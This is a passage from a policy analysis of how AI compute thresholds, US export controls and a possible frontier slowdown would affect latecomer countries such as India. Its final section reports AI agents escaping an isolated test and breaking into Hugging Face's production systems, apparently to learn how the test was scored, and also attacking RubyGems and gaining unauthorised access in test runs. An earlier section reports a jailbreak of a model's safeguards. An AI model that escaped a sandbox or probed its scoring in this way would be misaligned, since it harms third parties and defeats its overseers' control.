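Few measured costs are available because the duties are so new, so this estimate is rough. If a developer needs 15 specialists at $200,000 a year each, plus $2 million a year for outside testing and security, it would spend $5 million a year.

Crossing a threshold is itself expensive. On the H100 assumptions used above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, and 10^26 costs about $140 million. The compliance budget would add more than a third to the cost of a run that just crosses the EU's line, but only about 4% at California's. (The share of a developer's whole budget would be lower in both cases, since the final run is only part of what it spends on research, staff and failed attempts.)

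A $5 million compliance bill would be about 3% of the $150 to $200 million planned for Sarvam's trillion-parameter model. The $20 million a year assumed earlier, in the discussion of fixed costs, would be 10 to 13%, enough to matter. According to the Press Information Bureau, the Mission has given Sarvam financial and compute support worth 2.47 billion rupees, a little under $30 million. Even a $5 million bill would have used up nearly a fifth of that in one year, but the existing models Sarvam built with that support are too small to trigger the duties.

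California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which spares firms that can afford a large training run but have little income. The $5 million budget would be only 1% of revenue at that threshold. Neither the EU nor South Korea applies a revenue test to its compute-based duties, so Mistral must meet the same basic obligations as Google.

A revenue test reduces safety, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when its developer has few customers. California limits this problem by requiring incident reports from every developer above the compute threshold. A latecomer government that wanted similar relief in Europe could ask for cheaper ways to comply, such as a public laboratory that runs the tests, rather than an exemption from testing.

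### Evidence from European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018, offers evidence on whether regulation favours large firms. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that provide websites with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and social media tools. When someone opens a page, the browser also contacts these vendors' servers, so the researchers could see which vendors each site used.

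Researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a French user. One week after enforcement began, the sites' links to vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the top vendors, and market concentration, which rises as a few firms take larger shares, went up by 17%. Google and Facebook drove the increase.

Most of this had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year. *Management Science* published the study in 2023 as *Privacy and Market Concentration*, with the same main results.

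The rebound may have occurred because websites learned that they could ignore the law, rather than because the market adapted. Johnson and colleagues note that regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years and the researchers had no clean control group, so their one-week results are more reliable than their end-of-year results. They measured market shares, not prices or the number of new firms.

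Johnson and colleagues cite Peukert and co-authors, who also found higher concentration after the GDPR, and Jia and co-authors, who found that EU technology firms received less venture capital. Studies of cigarette and alcohol markets found that advertising restrictions increased concentration too. Regulation can help large firms, but none of these studies separates the effect of fixed compliance costs from other causes.

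The GDPR evidence supports the idea that regulation can shift buyers toward larger vendors better than it supports the fixed-cost premise. Websites dropped smaller vendors, perhaps because larger ones offered better products or seemed legally safer. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might similarly prefer one that has submitted a formal safety assessment to a regulator. An Indian developer below the threshold could then lose the sale even though the law imposes almost no requirements on it.

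Compute thresholds should still do less harm to small firms than the GDPR did. The GDPR applies to firms of any size that handle EU residents' data, while the duties for the largest models don't cover most developers. Websites' quick vendor changes in May 2018 are also weak evidence about AI, because a website can replace a vendor in an afternoon, but a new AI competitor needs months of training and tens of millions of dollars.

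Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of EU users cut more vendors than sites with many EU users or none. They suspect this was because the GDPR bases fines on a firm's worldwide revenue. The EU's AI Act similarly fines providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an Indian developer that makes 2% of its sales in Europe, leaving the European market may be the cheapest way to comply. It could still train the model, but it would lose customers that its American competitors kept.

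### If the thresholds don't move

How long a fixed threshold leaves a latecomer exempt depends on how fast it grows. If a developer's training compute grows by a factor g each year, the number of years t it takes to go from C to a threshold T is

t = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a developer that started from Sarvam's 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2026 would reach 10^25 around the end of 2028 and 10^26 in 2031. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, by 4 to 5 times a year according to Kumar and Manning. At 4.5 times a year, the developer would reach the same levels in late 2027 and 2029. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model could get there sooner than either rate suggests.

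Compliance would also become more expensive relative to training over time. If computing becomes 30% cheaper each year, a training run at 10^25 that costs $14 million today will cost about $5 million in three years, no more than a year's compliance in the rough budget above. A fixed threshold that at first covers only rich developers can therefore come to cover those with ordinary budgets too.

Regulators can avoid this by tying the threshold to the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. If Grok-3 were the reference, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and Sarvam's new model would be exempt even by the largest of its three estimates. The number of covered models would stay roughly constant, which would also help regulators with small staffs.

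But a threshold that moves with the frontier can exempt a model that is still dangerous. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier. Misuse by criminals seems to depend mostly on absolute capability. Distance matters more for unfamiliar dangers that appear first in the largest models, and for dangers that others have had time to build defences against.

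### More capability below the line

Better methods help latecomers by letting them get more from the same compute. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Sarvam AI reports that its 105-billion-parameter model, trained three years later with about 28 times less compute, scored 90.6%. That is roughly a threefold improvement in compute efficiency each year.

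The true rate could be much lower. MMLU questions have been online for years and may be in the training data, and Sarvam tested its own model. The model can also work through a problem at length before answering, which uses compute that the training total doesn't include. GPT-4 may still be better at tasks the test doesn't cover. Even so, a latecomer can now match GPT-4's score without coming near a threshold.

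DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much is possible just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Later training stages may well have taken the real total above it, but outsiders can't tell. The Decoder lists the model at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

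Incumbents can use the same methods and have more compute to use them with, so better methods may not narrow the gap with the leaders, even though they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. But the threshold isn't what maintains that gap, which matters for the argument about entrenchment.

The same progress gives regulators a reason to lower the threshold, but Epoch AI thinks they will have to raise it over time or cope with a large number of models. Officials will face pressure to raise it to protect latecomers and small agencies, and to lower it to keep the rule aimed at the same abilities. Testing what models can do would reduce this conflict, because regulators could exempt harmless large models from most duties and still cover dangerous small ones.

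### From a duty to a cap

A latecomer might accept a reporting duty today and worry that the same threshold will later be used for a ban. American policy offers a partial precedent. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. About fifteen months later, in January 2025, his administration's AI Diffusion Framework used the same threshold to restrict access. The threshold now defined "controlled models", which, as Kumar and Manning note, faced a number of requirements aimed at keeping the lead in AI with the United States and its allies. These included export licences for the parameters of closed models.

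The precedent is limited, because the framework didn't forbid anyone to train a model and the Trump administration rescinded it before developers had to comply. Officials in the EU and California would need new legislation to ban training, since neither law lets them do so. The EU comes closer, because the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk. The Commission would have to justify this for the particular model, and the provider could challenge any formal decision in court.

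Threshold duties make a cap easier to enforce because officials learn who trains the largest models and get used to checking compute records, which they would also need to do under a cap. Latecomers outside Europe and California would have no vote on a change from duties to a cap.

Refusing the duty gives them little protection, however, because legislators could impose a cap without it. If a model caused a serious accident, frightened legislators could set a cap within weeks, and governments with few test results would struggle to argue that it was too low. An Indian testing body with records of its own models would have evidence to present.

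## What happened when access to chips and models was restricted?

Caps on AI models are still hypothetical, but latecomers have already faced access controls. The United States has twice issued AI export restrictions that covered India. In January 2025 it published a worldwide quota system for chips, which it withdrew before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, then lifted the order less than three weeks later.

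### A quota for most of the world

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion rule a week before leaving office. The rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held 18 American partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and France, which could buy chips almost freely. Officials would normally refuse licences for exports to the bottom tier, which held China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes. India was in the middle tier with most of the world, including Switzerland and Singapore, so the tiers matched security ties with Washington more closely than wealth or stage of development.

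The rule measured chips by their processing power, but the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converts most of the limits into numbers of advanced GPUs. A buyer in India would have had several ways to buy chips.

| Route | Limit | Counts against India's quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | About 1,700 GPUs per buyer per year | No |
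| Ordinary licences | 50,000 GPUs for the whole country, 2025–27 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement between governments | Up to 100,000 GPUs for the whole country | Yes |
| An Indian company that Washington had vetted | 320,000 GPUs over two years | No |
| A vetted company from the top tier, such as an American cloud provider | 7% of its worldwide AI computing in any one country | No |

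Once a country had used up its quota, officials would refuse further ordinary licences.

The IndiaAI Mission alone might have fitted within these limits. In August 2025 its 38,000 GPUs belonged to many providers, and 15 providers placing small orders could have imported about 25,000 chips a year outside the quota. A single large cluster would have been harder to build. Each Blackwell chip counts as more than two of the older H100s, so the 10,000 that Sarvam plans to use would have taken nearly half of India's three-year quota.

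The quota was also fixed, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. On the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s working together could have matched the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 in about nine months. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the same chips would have needed nearly 15 years to match the largest run of early 2027.

More chips would not have freed an Indian developer from limits on training. Without the US government's permission, even a vetted company could not train a closed model in India above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, or rent computers to an Indian firm to do so. The threshold would have risen with the best published model. The rule hardly affected people who only used AI, since they could still access American models over the internet and rent computers to run models. It also let developers publish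 open-weight models.

India's electronics and semiconductor trade association expected little harm in the short run but worried about very large data centres. The government mostly used diplomacy. In February 2025, while the rule was still pending, Modi and Trump promised a joint plan to identify the obstacles to large data centres in India that use American technology.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Just before that date, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. By April 2026 the Commerce Department was promoting exports instead. The International Trade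 Administration invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign buyers, with applications open until 30 June. The same department issued the order to Anthropic in the middle of that period.

### Three days of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company judged it too dangerous to release publicly. It gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

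No Indian organisation was among them. That month, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting about the danger Mythos posed to Indian banks and told the banks to prepare a joint response. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world and should be included.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that fewer than ten were Indian, across government and the private sector. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) reported that each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start using the model. This may explain why India's IT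 ministry was still asking for access a month later.

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 for the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ered the company to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in export controls and suggested that AI companies might now need ways to check their users' nationality.

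The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks.

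Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read specific code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that holding every developer to this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check either account.

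### What Indian users lost

Mint interviewed several people in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, who had begun to use Fable 5 or planned to. Suvrankar Datta of Ashoka University had been about to test it on his team's medical benchmarks. "Everything stopped," he said, and the team went back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

Aryan Grover, whose start-up VetoAI builds AI agents for lawyers, expected Anthropic to relaunch Fable 5 only for Americans, which would leave him competing against teams with a better model. Akshat Jain, who runs a property-technology start-up, was relieved that the ban had come after only three days. After a month, he said, people would have hired staff, set budgets and built their work around the model.

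None of them described a business that had stopped working. They lost the advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 for 19 days, until Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Having to plan for a repeat may hurt them more. About 47% of Indian AI start-ups build applications, according to a survey that Mint cites, and many of those rely on a foreign model. Few could afford to train their own. Indian AI start-ups raised $860 million in 2025, one 150th of what American AI start-ups raised.

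Anthropic got the order lifted by adding safeguards. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes new classifiers, programs that screen requests and block those that look like preparation for an attack. At first they were crude and also caught some ordinary coding requests, which went to Opus 4.8 instead. The company also promised the government early access to future models for testing and more information about jailbreaks.

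### Who got Mythos back

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On 27 June, Anthropic said the government had let it restore the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100. Indian organisations were not included.

Reports disagree on whether Washington lifted its export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had done so. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement, as quoted in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026), mentions only Fable 5, and Financial Express reported in July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, which only the original Glasswing partners could use. Washington may have withdrawn the formal order but kept a say over new Glasswing members. Either way, Krishnan, of the IT ministry, was negotiating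 with American officials as well as with Anthropic.

India has since gained some access. By November 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had received a version of Mythos, a senior official told The Indian Express (*Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). That month Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now admits organisations through a Cyber Verification Program, whose tiers permit different uses. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Data Ingenious didn't say which tier it was in or describe anything it had done with the model.

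CERT-In is using Mythos on small datasets because the model runs on servers the agency doesn't control. To find the weak points in a power grid's software, CERT-In would have to show that software to an American company. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, so Indian officials had some reason to hesitate. CERT-In had also recently disclosed that AI agents, which The Indian Express traced to Anthropic and OpenAI, had accessed Indian companies' data without permission.

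### Working with what was available

Krishnan said in July that India could not wait for Mythos. CERT-In had set up what IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) calls a war room, where staff used other models to look for flaws in important software. Krishnan called those models 60 to 70% as capable as Mythos, according to Financial Express, but Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports him saying that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing. By the time CERT-In had Mythos, it was also testing alternatives said to offer 80 to 85% of Mythos's capability, according to Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी* (in Hindi).

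Nobody has explained how officials measured these figures. A model that finds 70% of the flaws in a payment system is useful, but an attacker with a better model needs only one of the flaws it missed. So the figures support both Krishnan's decision to start without Mythos and his continued requests for it.

The Indian government also stepped up its work on domestic AI. It asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and wanted more data centres in the country (Kumar, 2026, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). The IT ministry sped up its support for Indian models. Proposals were made for a fund of $5 billion a year, about 20 times the IndiaAI Mission's original annual budget (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

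According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the order lent weight to an earlier warning by Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, of "technological colonisation". The article contrasts him with Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder, who wants India to be the world's capital of AI applications. Each man's position suits his business, since Raghavan sells Indian models and Infosys builds software with other companies' models.

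Other people wanted better terms from Washington. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express that India should not settle for "discretionary access". He suggested that India seek the treatment allies get, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners based on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the consultancy AI&Beyond, wanted published criteria because case-by-case approval would let Washington use access as a bargaining tool.

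Companies also looked at open-weight models, including China's GLM-5.2 and Qwen. They can run these on computers in India, adapt them freely and stop paying for each request. No supplier can switch off a copy they have downloaded. Bindra warned that Washington might see wide use of Chinese models as a political signal. Aditya Verma of the astrology platform Astroyogi told Mint that the best closed models were still ahead in several areas, so his company splits its work among multiple suppliers.

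### Were these safety rules?

Officials justified both measures on national security grounds, but the dangers they named also appear in safety laws. The White House said that powerful AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. BIS listed "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models among its concerns in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). California's legislature had the same fears when it wrote its law for frontier developers.

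The Diffusion rule dealt with those fears by controlling where the technology went. It required strict protection against theft, a real safety measure because nobody can recall a stolen model. But it did not address whether an American laboratory's own model was safe for the public. A careful developer in Bengaluru would have needed permission for a training run that a careless one in Texas could start without it. The White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". These commercial and strategic aims give latecomers fair grounds to doubt that the rule was only about danger.

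The June order looks more like a safety measure, because it responded to a reported weakness in a model's safeguards and ended when the developer strengthened them. But its wording doesn't fit that purpose. If Fable 5 could help a foreign criminal break into a bank, it could help an American one too, and the order also shut out Datta's medical researchers. The order worked as a product recall only because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

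Project Glasswing has the best claim to be a safety rule, though a company wrote it. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, and chose organisations whose software could expose many people if attackers broke in. By that test Nasscom's request was a strong one, and leaving India out in April was hard to justify on safety grounds. (Anthropic may simply have started with the companies it knew.)

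Officials in Delhi had little reason to dwell on these distinctions, because each time a US decision determined how much frontier AI Indians could have. They also remembered similar refusals over nuclear, space and computing technology going back many years.

### The case for the controls

A staged release gives defenders a head start. Anthropic reported in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. If the company had published the model in April, criminals could have searched for the same flaws while developers were still writing the repairs. Indians benefit from those repairs without having the model, because Indian banks and ministries run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. Sitharaman's meeting shows that her government took the threat to the country's banks seriously, so she should want some limit on who can use such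 a model.

That benefit doesn't cover software that only India uses, such as the code behind its payment and identity systems, because an American partner is unlikely to check it. The safety argument therefore supports giving CERT-In early access under strict conditions, which is roughly what happened, though some months late.

Chip quotas have a similar defence. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, whereas a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. A country that re-exports chips to an embargoed buyer can undo years of control, so asking buyers in the middle tier to prove their security wasn't unreasonable. The White House also expected most orders to be small enough to need no licence. The fixed national quota is harder to defend, because it would have limited a trustworthy Indian company based on what other buyers in India had already bought.

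### Entrenchment, dependence or spread?

The Diffusion rule fits the entrenchment argument better than any threshold duty. It would have held a latecomer's chip supply nearly fixed while the leaders' grew, and the US government wanted frontier training to stay in the United States and a few partner countries. But the rule never took effect, so it is evidence of what an incumbent government was willing to do, and nobody can measure how far it would have slowed India. It would also have spared South Korea and France, which are latecomers too, so entrenchment under the rule depended on being outside the American alliance system as well as on being behind.

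The June order is weak evidence for entrenchment because it mostly affected people who use models and hardly affected people who build them. Anthropic, an incumbent, lost sales of its best products for almost three weeks, while Indian developers such as Gnani.ai gained a selling point. The order does show that buyers who depend on a supplier can be cut off. The 10% yearly risk of a cut-off used earlier was an assumption in an invented example. Buyers can now point to a real case, although it was short and they still had a good substitute.

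The delay in access to Mythos comes closer to entrenchment because it was longer and unequal. American infrastructure operators had Mythos 5 back in June, while India's CERT-In had its first access by November. This could matter commercially to software exporters, since customers may prefer a supplier whose code the best model has checked. Ajay Data, who runs Data Ingenious, seemed to think so when he announced that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers".

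Some evidence suggests that the order pushed users towards suppliers outside US control. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that during the shutdown the AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually readily and the Chinese models were also cheaper, so it's unclear from the rankings how much of the change the order caused. India also didn't abandon Anthropic, which by August was hiring senior staff in Bengaluru to sell to more Indian companies.

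The work that moved in June was mostly ordinary, such as coding and customer service. Nothing indicates that the order led anyone to obtain Mythos's ability to break into systems. The longer-term risk is that companies are unlikely to switch back once they have retrained staff and repeated their tests on an open-weight model. Anthropic can screen a request to Fable 5 and keep a record of it for 30 days, but it can do neither for a copy of Qwen on a server in Pune, where the user can also remove the model's safeguards.

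## Would slowing the frontier hold latecomers back?

A slowdown would limit what the leaders could build, whereas the American measures of 2025 and 2026 limited what latecomers could buy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up. MK (2026) reports in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Whether a slowdown would hold latecomers back depends mostly on who has to slow down.

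### Who has to stop

An invented example shows why. Suppose an index measures how capable a developer's best model is. The frontier stands at 165 points and gains 15 a year, while a latecomer stands at 120 and gains 10. The table shows where each would be after three years.

| Rule | Frontier | Latecomer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 150 | 60 |
| One-year pause at the frontier only | 195 | 150 | 45 |
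| Common cap at 170 points | 170 | 150 | 20 |
| Everyone stops for all three years | 165 | 120 | 45 |
| Only the latecomer stops for three years | 210 | 120 | 90 |

Except under the cap, the gap after t years is

gap = 45 + 15 × (t − p) − 10 × (t − q)

where p is the number of years the frontier pauses and q the number of years the latecomer does. Each year of a frontier-only pause makes the gap 15 points smaller than it would have been. Under the cap, the frontier reaches 170 in four months and stays there, and the latecomer draws level at the end of year five.

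A halt for everyone keeps the gap at 45 points, compared with 60 under no rule. But the latecomer ends up with a model at 120 points instead of 150, and it can't catch up while the halt lasts. A halt is even less attractive to a latecomer that expects to grow faster than the leaders, as Gerschenkron thought backward countries could. If the latecomer gained 20 points a year, the gap would shrink to 30 without any rule, but a halt would keep it at 45. A latecomer that wants to catch up therefore has reason to oppose a universal halt, but it may have reason to favour a pause at the frontier only, or a cap at a fixed level.

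Amodei asked for a slower pace rather than a stop, and a slightly slower pace may not narrow the gap. If the frontier gained 12 points a year instead of 15, the gap would still grow to 51 points. It would shrink only if the frontier gained less than the latecomer's 10 points a year.

The leaders could also make up for lost time. If they spent a one-year pause buying chips and testing better methods on small models, they might gain 30 points in the following year. The gap after three years would then be 60, the same as if nobody had paused. This is more likely if the pause covers only the final training runs than if it also covers research and chip purchases.

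A latecomer that reached a capability cap in year five would match its rivals' scores, but they would still have more customers and cheaper computing. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) forecasts that the biggest American cloud and data-centre companies will invest more than $750 billion in 2026. It also notes that a model with more users yields more data for improving the next one.

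The biggest obstacle to a frontier-only pause is political, because it would help the country in second place, which to the United States means China. Kumari reports that the US has opposed a broad halt, arguing that China would gain from it. American leaders would probably insist that any pause bind Chinese developers too. That condition wouldn't hurt India much, since its models are well behind both countries', but it would make an agreement harder to reach.

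### When latecomers learn from the leaders

Latecomers adapt open-weight models, rent foreign ones and copy published methods, so a pause at the frontier may slow them too. The example leaves this out because it assumes that all of the latecomer's progress comes from its own work.

Suppose the latecomer gains only 4 points a year on its own and another 0.4 for every point the frontier gains, which again makes 10 in a normal year. A one-year pause at the frontier sets it back 6 points. After three years it stands at 144 and the gap is 51, compared with 45 in the simple example and 60 with no rule. The change slows the latecomer more under the cap, where it would reach 170 points in year twelve instead of year five because the leaders would stop producing anything new for it to learn from.

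That is probably too pessimistic for a company that trains its own models from far behind, because it would still have years of published research to absorb during a pause. Companies that adapt other developers' open-weight models have much less to catch up on. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. At 15 points a year, that is less than 4 points, so a pause at the frontier would affect these companies within months.

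The three-month figure deserves some caution because it predates the models of 2026 and relies on benchmark scores, which can overstate the abilities of models trained with the tests in mind. It is also an average, and the lag may be longer for abilities that closed developers guard, such as Mythos's skill at finding software flaws.

Fewer developers may publish their models in future. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released notable models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and cites Meta's move towards closed models. Models already published stay open, but they become outdated, which matters most in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep improving. A slower frontier would at least let a bank in Nairobi use an open model for longer before having to replace it.

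Imported AI services could keep getting cheaper during a pause. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of processing a million tokens with a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 to $0.07. A limit on new capability wouldn't stop suppliers from making existing capability cheaper, and it might push them to compete harder on price.

The effect on researchers is harder to predict. From 2011 to 2024, India had a net loss of about 200 leading AI researchers and inventors a month, by far the largest in the World Bank's comparison, which leaves out China. The United States had a net gain of almost as many. A pause at American laboratories might keep more Indian researchers at home, though some of them would miss the chance to learn how very large training runs work.

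### What a year's delay would cost

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The Bank's growth projections are more modest. Its most optimistic scenario raises the potential growth of emerging and developing economies (the fastest they can grow without pushing up inflation) from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in the 2020s, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%.

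The extra 0.8 points of annual growth would make a developing economy about 8% larger after ten years. The International Monetary Fund estimates a gain of about 4% for Sub-Saharan Africa over the next decade "under the right circumstances", according to the Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). If the gains arrived evenly, delaying them all by a year would leave output about 0.8% lower in the first case and 0.4% lower in the second until the economy made up the lost year.

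These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The 4.9% scenario uses current rates of adoption, so it may understate what a country that adopts AI quickly could lose. The World Bank describes the global scenarios in its *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) as illustrative upper bounds. They assume the same productivity gains in rich and poor countries and leave out adoption, investment needs and spillovers between countries. Even for the United States, economists' estimates of the yearly productivity gain range from 0.07 percentage points to about 1.

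The projections also measure the benefit of AI as a whole, whereas a frontier pause would delay only new frontier models. Farmers could still get AI weather forecasts, and clinics could still screen X-rays with the models they have. In the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, rapid technical progress raises the share of jobs exposed to AI in poorer countries about fourfold, while rapid adoption raises the share of people who use it about twentyfold. The two ratios measure different things, so we can't compare them directly, but much of the gain doesn't require a better frontier model. Adoption also depends on infrastructure that new models won't provide, and nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity.

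In the Bank's model of Poland's economy, a country that adopts AI late loses gains it can't recover. That is a good reason for a latecomer not to discourage its own hospitals and small firms from using AI, but it has little bearing on whether a laboratory in San Francisco should wait a year before its next large training run.

Some latecomers might even welcome the extra time. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts only 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich ones, but India's exporters sell much of the work that AI does well. In South Asia, monthly job listings have fallen by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, says in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that Indian technology firms long hired graduates in large numbers for testing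 and basic coding and trained them on the job, which made the industry "in effect, a national skilling system". The industry is now hiring fewer graduates. Slower progress at the frontier would give colleges and employers more time to find another way to train beginners.

### Accidents that start elsewhere

Latecomers also bear some of the risk from laboratories they don't control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test and, without being told to, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers around the world share AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

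Sarvam publishes its models on Hugging Face, and many companies that adapt open-weight models download them there. Someone who controlled the site could replace a popular model with a version that leaks its users' data, and a start-up in Bengaluru or Lagos might install it without noticing. The July attack shows that latecomers are exposed to this risk, but it isn't evidence that they lost much.

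The Hugging Face attack also wasn't the only lapse. MK cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, two months earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That rate is low, but laboratories run such tests all the time, and the people affected never agreed to take part.

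Poorer countries are less able to cope when something goes wrong. By the World Bank's count, rich countries have more than 500 teams that respond to computer-security incidents, while only six low-income countries have a team in the leading international forum. Misuse of frontier models has already done damage in a latecomer. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents linked to 195 million taxpayer records.

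A pause is worth its cost to a latecomer if it reduces the expected loss from a disaster by more than that cost. Take an economy of $4 trillion, roughly the size of India's, and the optimistic gain of 0.8% a year. If a quarter of that gain depends on new frontier models, a one-year pause at the frontier costs the country 0.2% of its output, or $8 billion a year, and $80 billion over ten years. If the pause lowered the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, it would break even if the disaster would have cost the country $800 billion. If it lowered the chance by only 1 point, the disaster would have to cost $8 trillion, two years of the country's output.

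A breach like the one at Hugging Face almost certainly costs India far less than either sum. India's economic case for a pause therefore rests on much worse events, such as an epidemic or a long power grid failure, and on how much a pause would reduce their likelihood, which nobody can currently measure. Deaths in such events would matter more than lost output. Still, a frontier-only pause is fairly cheap insurance for a latecomer, because the leaders bear most of the cost.

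### Restraint at home

Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian research body, told CNA that slowing adoption was neither feasible nor desirable for India, where most workers face "too little diffusion, not too much". He argued that foreign companies would still sell AI to Indian customers, so domestic restraint would only stop Indian firms and workers from sharing in the gains, and that small and informal businesses would lose the most.

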